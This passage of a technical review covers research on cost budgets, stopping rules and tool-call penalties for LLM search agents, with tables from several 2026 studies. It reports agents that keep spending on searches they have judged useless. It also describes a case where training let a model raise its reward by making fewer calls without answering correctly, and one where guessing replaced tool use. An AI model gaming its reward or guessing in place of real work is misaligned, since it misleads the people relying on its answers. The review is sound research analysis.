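The researchers also built a fuller system, BATS, which uses the budget in planning and checking. It first separates broad clues, which can produce candidate answers, from narrow ones, which can only confirm them. It keeps a checklist of what it has tried and how many calls each attempt took. When the agent proposes an answer, a checking step compares it with every condition in the question. The system then accepts the answer, continues the same line of search, or abandons that line if it has found a contradiction or has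 too little budget left. Even after accepting an answer, BATS starts again and continues until it reaches one of its limits. Another model then picks the best of the accepted answers.

On BrowseComp, BATS raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy to 24.6%, nearly twice the standard agent's 12.6%. It also made about 101 tool calls per question instead of 16, and the cost per question rose from 9.9 cents to about $1.10. Over a hundred questions, that is about $100 more for 12 more right answers, or a little over $8 each. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the value of a right answer, which a budget doesn't specify. The limit on calls also didn't cover most of the spending, because at the study's rate of $0.001 per call, calls accounted for only about 10 cents of the $1.10 and tokens for the rest.

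Stopping at the first accepted answer is cheaper. On a similar set of Chinese questions, that version reached over 37% accuracy for about $0.23 per question. Running the standard agent several times and taking the most common answer cost more than $0.50 for a comparable result.

### Forecasting the cost of a plan

A count of past spending doesn't tell an agent whether it can afford to finish. INTENT, the system in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, estimates this before the harness runs a call. A small model simulates the rest of the run as if every call succeeded, and the system then allows for failures:

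expected cost of a step = price of the call / chance that it succeeds

An agent that keeps retrying a call with a 25% chance of success needs four attempts on average. A tool that charges 10 per call and works 25% of the time therefore costs 40 on average, while one that charges 30 and works 90% of the time costs about 33. This calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is wrong if a tool is out of service. INTENT adds up the expected costs of the steps and halves the total, because the estimate is deliberately pessimistic. If the result exceeds the remaining budget, the harness blocks the call and shows the agent the forecast.

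The test had 765 tasks, each with a budget of 50 and about 20 tools priced between 5 and 50. Overspending counted as failure.

| | GPT-4.1 mini: solved | Within budget | GPT-5 nano: solved | Within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prices shown | 19.1% | 34.5% | 18.1% | 24.7% |
| Prices and spending shown | 30.9% | 67.2% | 48.5% | 87.6% |
| Search over alternatives, overspending blocked | 44.9% | 100% | 57.2% | 100% |
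| INTENT | 63.8% | 100% | 76.0% | 100% |

Blocking keeps any agent within its budget, so the best evidence that forecasting helps is the improvement from the third row to the fourth. INTENT also spent less on tools, averaging 25 and 29 units compared with about 35 for the method in the third row. Those figures exclude computation, and INTENT used roughly three times as many tokens as an agent that was simply shown its prices and spending. INTENT also performed better when the experimenters raised or lowered the prices of useful tools by up to half.

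### Newer models

Later studies suggest that stronger models don't necessarily manage budgets better. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five frontier agents to predict a range for their remaining budget at each step and to warn the user if they were unlikely to finish. The agents were consistently too optimistic and kept spending on tasks that were likely to fail. Their general ability correlated only weakly (about 0.35) with their awareness of the budget.

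Wu and colleagues tested whether agents spend more when it would help. In their price list, a local search costs 18 units and a deep research tool costs 260. On 115 questions that required deep research, a successful run cost about 322 units. GPT-5.4 used the tool on none of these questions when its budget was 202 units, on one when it was 370, and on three when it was 644. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite mistake when given 72 questions that a cheap search could answer. Its use of deep research rose from 1.4% to 19.4% as its budget rose from 90 to 480 units.

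Among the three agents whose spending Wu and colleagues tracked, GPT-5.4 spent the least per task, at 97 units, but it succeeded on only 3.9% of tasks, so it spent about 2,500 units per success. A Claude Sonnet model spent 207 units per task and about 860 per success. GPT-5.4 often made no tool calls at all, so its result may partly reflect the prompt or the harness. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 solved far more of the tasks (65% and 56%) in commercial coding harnesses, but Wu and colleagues couldn't track which priced actions they chose.

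## Deciding when further searching is useless

A budget limits how many searches an agent can make, but it doesn't show whether the next one will find anything. To measure that, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World*, built an artificial search engine. They generated 1,608 questions about imagined future events involving real people and companies, so that no model could answer from memory. Each question depends on a fixed list of facts. One asks whether Manchester United or Borussia Dortmund will get more playing time out of the young footballers they transfer to each other between 2026 and 2028. The answer depends on seven facts, including the birth dates and minutes played of two invented players.

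A language model answers each of the agent's queries by writing four news snippets. The model reveals a fact only if the query asks for one detail about one person or thing, so an agent that pastes in the whole question gets just background. This lets the experimenters count how many new facts the agent gets from each query.

### How quickly searches stop helping

For GPT-5 and MindWatcher, a 32-billion-parameter search agent, the number of new facts per call dropped quickly over the first three calls and then fluctuated. In MindWatcher's longer runs, it fell again after the twelfth call and was close to zero from the sixteenth. The queries also got worse. About 31% of MindWatcher's first queries matched a fact on the list, but the average over the first twelve was 21%. MiniMax-m2.1 often made more than 20 calls, and its match rate fell from 23% to 13%, though its number of new facts per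 call declined more slowly.

These agents still had facts left to find. Across all the questions, MindWatcher found 35% of the facts and answered 39% of the questions correctly. When Chen and colleagues gave it every fact, it answered 85% correctly. Showing it examples of well-phrased queries raised its score with search from 39% to 48%. An agent that gets a run of empty results may therefore be phrasing its queries badly, and it should change the query before giving up. Other models gave up far too early. Qwen3-32B averaged fewer than two calls per question and found 12% of the facts.

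Studies of agents using ordinary search tools report mixed results on whether further searching helps. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compares six agents and reports that they often find useful evidence early, then run many more searches that add little. *SciExplore* (2026) reports that systems that search more are markedly more accurate on scientific questions, but it compares different products, and the ones that search most were built for long research tasks.

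*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) is a cleaner test, because it varies the number of calls for the same model. In a fact check of GPT-5.4's cited claims, accuracy fell from 79% with 2 calls to 46% with 10 and 17% with 150, the maximum. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant, so the errors came from how the model used the pages. An extra search can therefore make the claims less accurate, even if it takes no time or money. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) finds that searching helps models with questions that have an answer but makes them worse at declining the ones that don't.

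### When to search again and when to ask

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) derives a rule for an agent that can either search for a missing detail or ask a person. In the paper's running example, an agent preparing a purchase needs to know the longest delivery time its manager would accept. Earlier orders may contain the answer, or only the manager may know it.

Let *p* be the chance that the records contain the answer, and α the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

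q(*k*) = *p*α(1 − α)<sup>*k*</sup> / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − α)<sup>*k*</sup>)

This chance falls with every failure, because each failure makes it more likely that the records don't contain the answer at all. Now suppose the agent has sent its question and the manager is busy. The manager is free in any given period with probability *a*, each period of delay costs *w*, answering costs η in the manager's time, and a search costs *c*. The agent should search again if

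q(*k*) × (η + *w*/*a*) > *c*

A successful search saves the amount in brackets, which covers the manager's effort and an average wait of 1/*a* periods. With *w* = η = 1 and *a* = 0.5, this amount is 3. The table uses Wang and colleagues' other values, *p* = 0.6, α = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1.

| Failed searches | Chance the records have the answer | Chance the next search finds it | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
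| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

After five failures, another search would save 0.07 on average and cost 0.10, so the agent should stop searching and wait. The number of failures it should tolerate depends heavily on how reliable the search is. If α were 0.2, the first search would have only a 12% chance of success, but the agent should tolerate ten failures, because each failure of an unreliable search gives little evidence about whether the answer is there.

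The best time to send the question depends on the cost of interrupting the manager. If that cost is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask immediately, keep searching while it waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. It should ask after one failure at a cost of 3, after three failures at a cost of 8, and after six at a cost of 60. An agent with other work should sometimes ask sooner than an idle one, because it can do that work while it waits for the reply.

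Applying the rule requires values for *p* and α, which agents rarely know. The agent must also notice when a search has failed and use that failure to decide what to do next.

### Noticing failure without acting on it

To test whether agents do this, *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gave seven of them a search tool that could fail silently. Each question requires two facts from a collection of ten paragraphs, and the agent has eight actions, each of which can be a search, a keyword lookup or an answer. When the tool fails, the harness replaces the result with a paragraph that belongs to another question, so the agent sees ordinary text unrelated to its query.

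The tool followed one of six patterns: it worked throughout, failed throughout, failed for the first one, two or three results and then recovered, or worked twice and then failed for good. An agent that always gives up early does badly when the tool recovers, and an agent that never gives up wastes actions when the tool stays broken.

At each step, the experimenters recorded the agent's judgment of the latest result, its estimate of its chances, and its action. They asked whether the result was useful or useless in a copy of the conversation, so that the question could not influence the run. In other copies, they asked how likely the agent was to succeed if it continued and if it answered immediately.

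Every model whose judgments the team recorded called a dead tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Four of the five models also called a paragraph with a needed fact useful at least 77% of the time when they first saw it, so most weren't just calling everything useless.

The models kept searching even after judging their results useless. After calling five results in a row useless, Qwen3-8B gave an answer on 1 of 292 questions, Llama-3.1-8B on 1 of 282 and the larger Qwen3-32B on 19 of 284. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 called every result irrelevant, recalled at the sixth step that the Barlow in the question was in a band, and kept searching until it ran out of actions. When the harness forced Haiku to answer after five results it had judged useless, it was right on 114 of 284 questions, but without that intervention it answered only one of them.

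Overconfidence in further searching doesn't seem to fully explain why the agents kept searching. Qwen3-8B did overestimate its chance of success if it continued, but Qwen2.5-7B kept searching even though it overestimated its chance of success if it answered immediately. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favored answering.

### Telling evidence from the clock

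An agent that answers late in a run might be reacting to a string of failures or running out of time. When a tool fails from the start, the two look identical because the number of failures rises with every step. A simulated agent that always answers at its sixth action, whatever the results, scores +0.50 on the obvious measure, which is whether agents answer more often after four or five failures than after one or two.

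Zhang and colleagues therefore compare runs at the same step:

contrast = chance of answering when every result so far looked useless − chance of answering when the latest looked useless but an earlier one looked useful

If an agent answers after five results in 50% of the runs where all five looked useless, but in only 10% of the runs where it had found something useful, the contrast is +0.40, and the agent is responding to the string of failures. An agent that stops based only on the number of steps taken or a deadline scores zero, because both sets of runs are at the same step and it answers equally often in each. The measure combines the decisions after three to six results and leaves out the last action, when every agent has a reason to answer.

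A negative contrast is harder to interpret, because an agent that already holds useful evidence may be right to answer. In a separate statistical model that accounted for this, each further useless result lowered the chance of answering by only 0.01 to 0.02 for the language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### Six remedies

The team then tried to get the agents to stop. Each cell below shows the average success rate across the six failure patterns, with the contrast in brackets.

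| Remedy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.2% (−0.11) | 26.3% (−0.02) | 44.8% (−0.06) | 50.9% (−0.07) |
| Permission to answer from memory | 21.3% (−0.16) | 26.9% (−0.19) | 42.3% (−0.32) | 51.7% (+0.01) |
| Stated budget | 32.8% (−0.18) | 31.2% (−0.10) | 46.4% (−0.20) | 58.1% (0.00) |
| Stopping rule in the prompt | 20.6% (−0.31) | 26.7% (+0.09) | 43.9% (−0.18) | 52.6% (+0.08) |
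| Price per call | 32.6% (−0.18) | 31.7% (−0.17) | 45.8% (−0.19) | 57.5% (+0.09) |
| Running count | 36.0% (−0.24) | 26.6% (−0.14) | 42.6% (−0.15) | – |
| Rule enforced by the harness | 23.7% (+0.33) | 32.8% (+0.37) | 47.4% (+0.33) | 57.2% (+0.33) |
| Budget and enforced rule | 37.5% (+0.21) | 33.7% (+0.27) | 47.8% (+0.20) | 57.8% (+0.19) |

Permission changed little for two of the models but made Qwen3-8B answer too early. When the tool would have recovered after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered 55% of questions before getting any real results.

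The budget prompt stated the limit of eight actions, showed how many remained, and warned that an unanswered question would count as wrong. It raised success for all four models. But on a dead tool, the three smaller models gave 51% to 79% of their answers on the last allowed action, so they were responding to the action limit.

The prompt with the stopping rule instructed agents to answer from memory after five useless results in a row. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B partly followed the rule, while the other two models answered early regardless of what they had found. Agents lost 0.05 points per call and earned 1 point for a correct answer. As in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, the agent had to weigh the penalty against the benefit of another call itself, and for the smaller models the penalty had no effect beyond that of the budget.

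With the running count, the harness added each judgment and the current number of useless results to the conversation, and prompted the agent to weigh continuing against answering. The agents still did not use the count to decide when to stop. Qwen2.5-7B improved a great deal, but only because it began stopping early in general.

The enforced rule takes the decision to stop searching away from the model. After five consecutive "useless" judgments, the harness removes the search tools, so the model can only answer. The harness produces the positive contrasts in that row by design, so the important result is that success rose for all four models. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it rose from 50.1% to 59.8%.

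Some of that gain came from making agents answer at all. In a control experiment, the harness ignored the models' judgments and labeled results "useless" at random, at each model's usual rate. Random stopping produced 3.4 of the 4.5 points gained for Qwen2.5-7B and 3.5 of the 6.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-8B was the only model for which most of the improvement (2.1 of 2.6 points) depended on stopping at the right moment. A crude program that called a result useless when it shared few words with the question did about as well as the models' own judgments.

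### Doubling the budget

The stated budget and the enforced rule produced similar success rates for Qwen3-8B on a dead tool, so the team doubled the limit to 16 actions to tell them apart.

| Remedy | Limit | Typical answering step | Tool calls | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated budget | 8 | 8 | 5.8 | 20.3% |
| Stated budget | 16 | 16 | 12.0 | 18.3% |
| Enforced rule | 8 | 6 | 5.1 | 15.3% |
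| Enforced rule | 16 | 6 | 5.5 | 16.0% |
| Both | 8 | 6 | 4.3 | 27.0% |
| Both | 16 | 6 | 4.4 | 22.0% |

With the budget alone, the agent made about twice as many calls and gained nothing. Qwen3-32B moved less, from the sixth action to the seventh, but it also made 46% more calls for no clear gain. An agent that waits for its deadline avoids wasted calls only if someone has set the deadline well. The Budget Tracker shows an agent the same kind of count, so it may also lead to wasted calls when the limit is generous.

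The enforced rule adds overhead because the harness requires a judgment after every result. If each judgment took as many resources as a search, the rule would not be worth using. The team replaced the separate judgment calls with a scan of the agent's written reasoning for phrases that dismiss a result. For three of the four models, this kept success within about one point of the original rule. It failed for Qwen2.5-7B, which rarely writes down an assessment of a result.

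### Larger and better-trained models

Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose stopping partly followed the evidence without help. The team had not saved most of the model's judgments, so they calculated its contrast from when the tool actually failed, and got +0.12. With a dead tool, the model gave an answer on 69 of 100 questions. But on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule took effect, the unaided model had used its whole budget. The rule raised its success on a dead tool from 40% to 51%. Over all six patterns, the gain was about two points, which could be due to chance.

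Letting a model reason at length made it stop searching earlier, but did not make it better at judging when to stop. In its reasoning mode, Qwen3-32B answered on 97% of questions with a dead tool, compared with 11% without it. But when the tool would have recovered after two failures, the model still answered before seeing a real result 47% of the time. Search-R1 was trained to use a search engine through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. This training did not teach it when to stop searching, and it used its whole search budget on 45% of questions with a dead tool.

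### The case against forcing an agent to stop

Given these results, a developer could reasonably leave out the enforced rule. Compared with the rule, a stated budget worked better for Qwen2.5-7B, slightly better for Qwen3-32B, and nearly as well for the other two. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better still with a price in its prompt, scoring 66.3% on 200 questions, compared with 61.1% under the enforced rule and 51.8% unaided. Some of that lead, but probably not all of it, comes from a reminder about answer format that only the later runs included. Haiku's decision to stop did not depend on the evidence when it had the price, and for a short task with a fixed limit it didn't need to.

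The scoring also favored forced answers, because a wrong answer and no answer both earned zero. When the three smaller models answered after five useless results, they were right 15% to 17% of the time, compared with 1% to 7% when they kept searching. But about five in six of the forced answers were wrong, and someone using a real search agent would usually prefer to hear that the search had failed. The rule's largest gains, 13 to 20 points, came on a set of true-or-false claims, where a guess is right half the time.

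A backup tool avoids this problem because the agent can abandon the broken one without having to guess. Zhang and colleagues offered agents a slower, costlier search over an intact copy of the same paragraphs. Qwen3-32B had switched to it by the fourth action on 95% of questions, but Llama-3.1-8B had done so on only 17%. When the harness disabled the broken tool after five useless results, Llama's success rate rose from 5% to 22%. Disabling the tool seems a better use of enforcement than demanding an answer.

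The failures were also artificial, since an unrelated paragraph is easier to spot than the stale or slightly off-topic pages that real tools return. When the team used paragraphs on the right topic, the models labeled 84% to 97% of them useless and the enforced rule still helped. When they used the right pages with the key sentences removed, the stated budget did better than the rule. The threshold of five also suited sources that recover within three failures. With a tool that recovered after five failures, the rule cut Qwen3-8B's success from 41% to 20%, because the agent had to answer just before the tool recovered. Under the search-or-ask formula, the number of failures to tolerate should depend on the source rather than be fixed.

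Most of the models tested are also small. The team used Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6-sol to label data but tested neither as a search agent. Sonnet 5's partial success suggests that newer models may need the rule less. The evidence for enforcing the rule is strongest for small models on long budgets, where waiting for the deadline wastes the most.

### Learning where to stop

A fixed count is easy to check but blunt. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, train a small classifier to choose the stopping point instead. Their setting is slightly different. Before an agent starts, some other program ranks the available tools by relevance, and the classifier decides how far down the list to go. The payoff is

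payoff = (1 if the chosen tools include everything the task needs, otherwise 0) − λ × total cost of the tools

Suppose each tool costs 1, λ is 0.12, and the task needs the tools ranked first and third.

| Tools taken | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 0 | −0.12 | −0.24 | 0.64 | 0.52 |

Looking one step ahead fails here too, because each of the first two tools lowers the payoff. The classifier's training instead compares stopping now with the best result available further down the list. Stopping at two tools would lose 0.88, and going on from three would lose at least 0.12. Training weights each mistake by the payoff it loses, so the classifier learns more strongly to avoid stopping too early than to avoid taking one tool too many.

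On 67 customer-service tasks with equal tool costs, this method had an average payoff of 0.400. Using the same number of tools for every task gave 0.277, and a classifier that predicted whether the tools so far were sufficient gave 0.352. Perfect knowledge of what each task needed would have given 0.513. The gap between the two classifiers fits the finding in *Calibration Is Not Control* that an accurate estimate of the present situation can still be a poor guide to action.

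The advantage was less consistent elsewhere. On 114 telecom tasks with unequal costs, the method and the fixed number of tools both earned about zero, and 28 airline tasks were too few to tell the methods apart. In live runs of the customer-service tasks, agents saw 4.4 of 7 information tools on average and succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 58% when they saw all seven, but that difference could be chance. The classifier also chooses before any tool has run, so it could not respond if a search engine stopped working halfway through. The enforced rule does respond to such a failure, but it ignores the cost of a search and the value of an answer.

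*When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) places a learned judge inside the search loop. The judge, a 2-billion-parameter model, assesses whether Search-R1 has found enough. It reduced the number of searches while keeping the loss of accuracy within a preset limit of two percentage points. According to the paper, this doesn't establish that stopping is safe.

Enforcement can also be limited to training. *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that scores each search by how new and how helpful the result is. After several low scores in a row, the controller inserts the message "Stop searching". If the agent tries to stop while searches are still useful, the controller tells it to make one more. The messages become rarer as training goes on, and the finished agent works without them. A 3-billion-parameter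 model trained this way made fewer searches on simple questions than one trained without the controller (1.6 instead of 2.0) and more on questions that need several facts (2.4 instead of 1.8).

The team tested the model's stopping points by forcing one more search or removing the last one. On the simple questions, the model was right 53.3% of the time at its own stopping point, 51.8% with an extra search, and 40.1% without the last search. On the harder questions, the figures were 40.2%, 38.1% and 29.4%. The model had learned to stop at a sensible point for accuracy, although its training reward did not penalize searches.

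## Charging for tool calls during training

Training can teach an agent to avoid needless tool calls by making each call lower the reward. *Calibrate-Then-Act* did this with its discount factor, but most researchers subtract a penalty or compare attempts by the number of calls they used. It is hard to remove needless calls without removing useful ones, because an agent penalized for every call may learn to guess instead.

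### The value of computation

The idea is older than language models. In *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald asked when a program should stop thinking and act. Their answer has the same form as the value of information. Suppose a step of reasoning *c* would move the program from its present beliefs *b* to new beliefs *b*′. The value of computation is

VOC(*c*) = Σ p(*b*′) V(*b*′) − V(*b*) − cost(*c*)

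where V has the same meaning as before, and the program stops thinking once no step has a value above zero. Reasoning brings in no new facts, but it can still change which action looks best.

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, turned this into a training reward. For a question *x* with the right answer *y*, a written chain of reasoning *z* earns

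reward = log P(*y* | *x*, *z*) − log P(*y* | *x*) − γ × (tokens in *z*)

The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raised the model's own probability of giving the right answer, and γ sets the penalty per token. Raising that probability from 20% to 80% adds 1.39 to the reward before the penalty, and so does raising it from 1% to 4%, although the first improvement produces twenty times as many additional right answers. The formula also requires the right answer, which a developer has during training but an agent at work does not, so training has to teach the agent to judge when reasoning is worthwhile without calculating it.

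De Sabbata and colleagues had a model write four reasoning chains per question, discarded those that scored below the question's average, and trained the original model on the rest. They ran this cycle five times. Llama-3.1-8B trained this way wrote 146 tokens per question, compared with 215 when trained with STaR, an earlier method that keeps chains that reach the right answer, whatever their length. Accuracy was about the same.

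A model that writes less on average hasn't necessarily learned which questions need less reasoning. The team therefore separated the questions a model could answer without reasoning (easy) from those it couldn't (hard). The 3-billion-parameter model wrote 50% less on easy questions than on hard ones, compared with 34% less under STaR. The 8-billion-parameter model wrote 36% less on easy questions with either method, so it had learned to write less on both kinds of question. The experiments covered only written reasoning, and the team named the cost of tool calls as the next thing to add.

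### Why paying only for right answers permits waste

When training rewards only correct answers, extra searches carry no penalty. That alone wouldn't make an agent search more, but searches help on some questions and rarely hurt on others, so attempts with more searches score higher on average. The agent then learns to search even on questions that don't need it.

The waste is also easy to miss in a test of accuracy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spurious Tool Use* that an agent can run a search, ignore the result and still answer correctly. Search-R1, the search agent whose training rewarded only correct answers, shows how heavy the overuse can be. With a limit of four searches per question, a 7-billion-parameter version averaged 3.3 on one set of factual questions and 3.7 on another.

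### Four ways to charge for a call

In *Translate-R1*, Jayarao, Dwivedi and colleagues at Amazon (2026) tested four penalties for tool calls on a single task. They trained a model that could call a translation tool when a question arrived in a language it handled poorly. In the formulas below, the answer reward *r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The simplest is a flat charge for every call:

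reward = *r* − λ × (number of calls)

A flat penalty per tool call applies whether or not the call helped. It is the same for a search and a deletion, so it can't replace a penalty for side effects.

The second charge, OTC, comes from Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*. It compares the number of calls in an attempt, *m*, with the fewest calls that have so far produced a right answer to the same question, *n*. The reward is

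*r* × cos(π*m* / (2*m* + *c*)) if *n* = 0

*r* × sin(π*m* / (*m* + *n*)) if *n* > 0

where *c* is a constant that Wang and colleagues set to the maximum number of calls. A right attempt that matches the record earns 1. If the record is two calls, a right answer after four calls earns 0.87. If the agent has ever answered correctly with no calls and *c* is 4, two calls earn 0.71 and four earn 0.50. A wrong answer always earns zero because the formula multiplies the two scores. When the team added them instead, the model raised its reward by making fewer calls without answering correctly.

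OTC reduced searching in both search agents, but accuracy fell much more in the smaller one. With Qwen2.5-7B, it cut searches on the first set of factual questions from 3.28 to 1.04 per question, and accuracy barely changed, from 44.9% to 44.6%. With Qwen2.5-3B, it cut searches from 1.74 to 1.01, and accuracy fell from 40.3% to 35.5%. The smaller model had been searching less and probably knew fewer of the answers, so a larger share of its searches were useful.

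Wang and colleagues emphasize "tool productivity", the number of right answers per call, which more than tripled for the larger model. This is a poor target by itself because a model that never searches has infinite productivity, but a 7-billion-parameter model without search answered only 27% of the same questions correctly.

The third charge, a group comparison, adapts a method that NVIDIA used to shorten its Nemotron 3 Nano model's responses. It changes the reward only for right attempts:

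reward = *r* − λ*w*

Here *w* reflects how many calls an attempt made compared with the other right attempts in its group. It is negative for attempts with few calls and positive for attempts with many. Because *w* averages zero, the right attempts with few calls gain in total what those with many lose.

Jayarao and colleagues apply the adjustment only if at least *K* attempts in the group were right without the tool and at least one right attempt used it. Otherwise, every attempt keeps its original reward. They set *K* to 6 in groups of 8.

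### One group of attempts under each charge

Suppose an agent attempts a question four times. It answers correctly with no calls, two calls and four calls, and incorrectly with no calls. The table uses λ = 0.1 and *c* = 4. For the group comparison, *w* is the number of calls above or below two, the average for correct attempts. The gate requires three of the four attempts to be correct without the tool. Each cell shows the reward, with the GRPO advantage in brackets.

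| Attempt | No charge | Flat charge | OTC | Group comparison | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 0 calls | 1 (+0.58) | 1 (+1.07) | 1 (+1.23) | 1.2 (+0.99) | 1 (+0.58) |
| Right, 2 calls | 1 (+0.58) | 0.8 (+0.53) | 0.71 (+0.43) | 1 (+0.55) | 1 (+0.58) |
| Right, 4 calls | 1 (+0.58) | 0.6 (0.00) | 0.5 (−0.14) | 0.8 (+0.11) | 1 (+0.58) |
| Wrong, 0 calls | 0 (−1.73) | 0 (−1.60) | 0 (−1.51) | 0 (−1.65) | 0 (−1.73) |

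The flat charge, OTC and the group comparison all favor the right answer without calls, whether the agent knew it or guessed it. In this group, the agent succeeded in one of two attempts without the tool and in both attempts with it. The sum of the advantages of the two attempts without calls gives the overall push toward or away from answering unaided. It is −1.15 with no charge, −0.66 with the group comparison, −0.53 with the flat charge and −0.28 with OTC, so training still favors the tool under all three methods, but much less strongly than with no charge.

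A higher charge pushes the agent away from the tool instead. At a flat charge of 0.25 per call, the right answers after two and four calls score 0.5 and 0, so the agent scores higher on average without the tool. The right answer after four calls also scores the same as the wrong guess. *CARE-PO* (2026) warns that charges can equalize all the scores in a group this way, which leaves GRPO with no learning signal.

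The gate stays closed here because only one attempt was right without the tool, so training still pushes the agent toward the tool at full strength. But it also gives the agent no reason to prefer two calls to four. The gate opens only for questions the agent can answer without any calls, so it wouldn't help with an agent that needs two searches and makes ten.

### Paying for translations

The main experiment used Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and 22 languages. Six were high-resource languages with many online speakers, such as French and Japanese. Twelve were low-resource languages, such as Hausa and Quechua, and four had even fewer online speakers. The model could call the translator, a much larger language model, up to twice per task. The prompts for mathematics and multiple-choice questions did not name the language, so the model had to judge for itself whether it understood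 the text.

The table gives scores in percent. The figures in brackets are the calls made, as a percentage of the two allowed.

| | Math, high-resource | Math, low-resource | Multiple choice, high-resource | Multiple choice, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.3 (1) | 30.1 (7) | 82.3 (0) | 49.3 (1) |
| No charge | 64.3 (88) | 62.8 (93) | 82.3 (77) | 76.0 (66) |
| Flat charge | 65.7 (1) | 51.5 (28) | 82.0 (0) | 48.7 (1) |
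| OTC | 66.0 (2) | 42.2 (23) | 82.7 (0) | 50.2 (2) |
| Group comparison | 67.7 (1) | 49.2 (27) | 81.3 (0) | 51.3 (2) |
| Gated | 65.3 (27) | 61.2 (56) | 80.7 (20) | 74.5 (48) |

Without a charge, the model learned to translate almost everything. This more than doubled its score on mathematics in low-resource languages but did not raise it in high-resource ones. The model often called the translator again to translate its answer back, even when the answer was a number.

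The three ungated charges removed the wasteful tool calls, but also much of the tool's benefit. The loss was largest on low-resource multiple-choice questions, where agents trained with these charges hardly used the translator and scored about 25 points lower than the agent that translated freely. They also scored slightly below the 54.0% of an agent trained without the tool.

### How a charge teaches guessing

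On multiple choice, translation was still worth using despite the charge. The agent trained without the charge scored 76.0. Deducting 0.1 for each of two calls on every question would have lowered that to 56.0, still above the 48.7 of the agent trained with the charge. Training with the charge had therefore settled on a worse policy, even by the standard of its own reward. On low-resource mathematics, the two agents would have come out about even. Changing the charge to anything between 0.05 and 0.3 made little difference.

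Jayarao and colleagues attribute the decline in tool use to lucky answers. An agent that can't read a question will sometimes pick the right option anyway, which makes the necessary calls in the same group look wasteful. The agent then calls less, so more of its right answers come from guesses, and it eventually stops using the tool. OTC makes this worse in one respect, because it keeps the lowest number of calls from earlier rounds of training, so a single lucky guess can permanently set the record for that question to zero.

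The pattern across tasks fits this account. The charged agents dropped nearly all their tool calls on multiple choice, the easiest task to guess, and kept some in mathematics. Translation can't be done by luck, and there they still called the translator about once per task. In the languages with the fewest online speakers, they scored as well as the gated agent or better.

Lucky answers are a weaker explanation for the results of the flat charge, since it applies whether or not another attempt succeeded. Lack of practice may matter more. The model used the translator about 1% of the times it could before training and about 1% afterwards, so it never took up the tool. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty early in training can discourage an agent from trying tools before it has learned what they are good for. A developer could introduce the charge later, once the agent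 uses the tool competently, but none of the four schemes does this.

The gate requires more correct unaided attempts than luck is likely to produce. Suppose one attempt in a group of eight uses the translator and succeeds, and the other seven are guesses with a 25% chance of being right. At least one guess will be right 87% of the time, which is enough for the group comparison to penalize the translation. At least six will be right only about 0.1% of the time. If the agent understands the language and is right 90% of the time unaided, the gate opens in 85% of such groups.

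The gated agent kept most of the benefit of free translation in languages it had never seen in training. On multiple-choice questions in six such low-resource languages, it scored 73.7%, compared with 75.7% for free translation, 47.0% for OTC and 44.7% for the flat charge.

The agent still translated more than it needed to, using about a quarter of its allowed calls in the high-resource languages for no clear gain. One possible reason is that, under the formula, the gate can't open when three or more attempts in a group of eight use the tool, because at most five can then be right without it. The gate can therefore keep a weak habit from growing on a question but can't break an established one. The per-question results look consistent with this, because the agent tended to translate in either nearly all of its attempts at a question or almost none.

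The gate also needs tuning. Lowering *K* from 6 to 4 reduced tool use on mathematics in low-resource languages from 58% to 38%. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the team used a stricter gate and a charge ten times smaller. A developer who already knows which languages the model handles well could turn the translator off for those. Training the model to choose makes more sense when the need for translation varies from question to question, or when nobody has measured the model's ability.

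Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *AdaTIR* (2026) reports that OTC reduces accuracy, citing a drop of 14.2% as an example. That figure matches the relative fall from 23.3% to 20.0% in OTC's own results on a 30-problem mathematics competition, a difference of one problem. In *ToolSciVer* (2026), where agents check scientific claims against charts and tables, adding an OTC term raised accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points and cut calls from 1.05 to 0.74 per claim. So charging for tool calls doesn't always lead agents to guess. The risk seems greatest when guesses often succeed and the agent has not yet learned to use the tool.

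### Charging only for needless calls

Another approach is to identify needless calls and penalize only those. Yang and colleagues did this to correct a bad habit. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from running code. In each experiment, they attached an irrelevant marker, such as a label resembling a web index entry, to every factual question. They then attached the same marker to mathematics problems the model had not seen.

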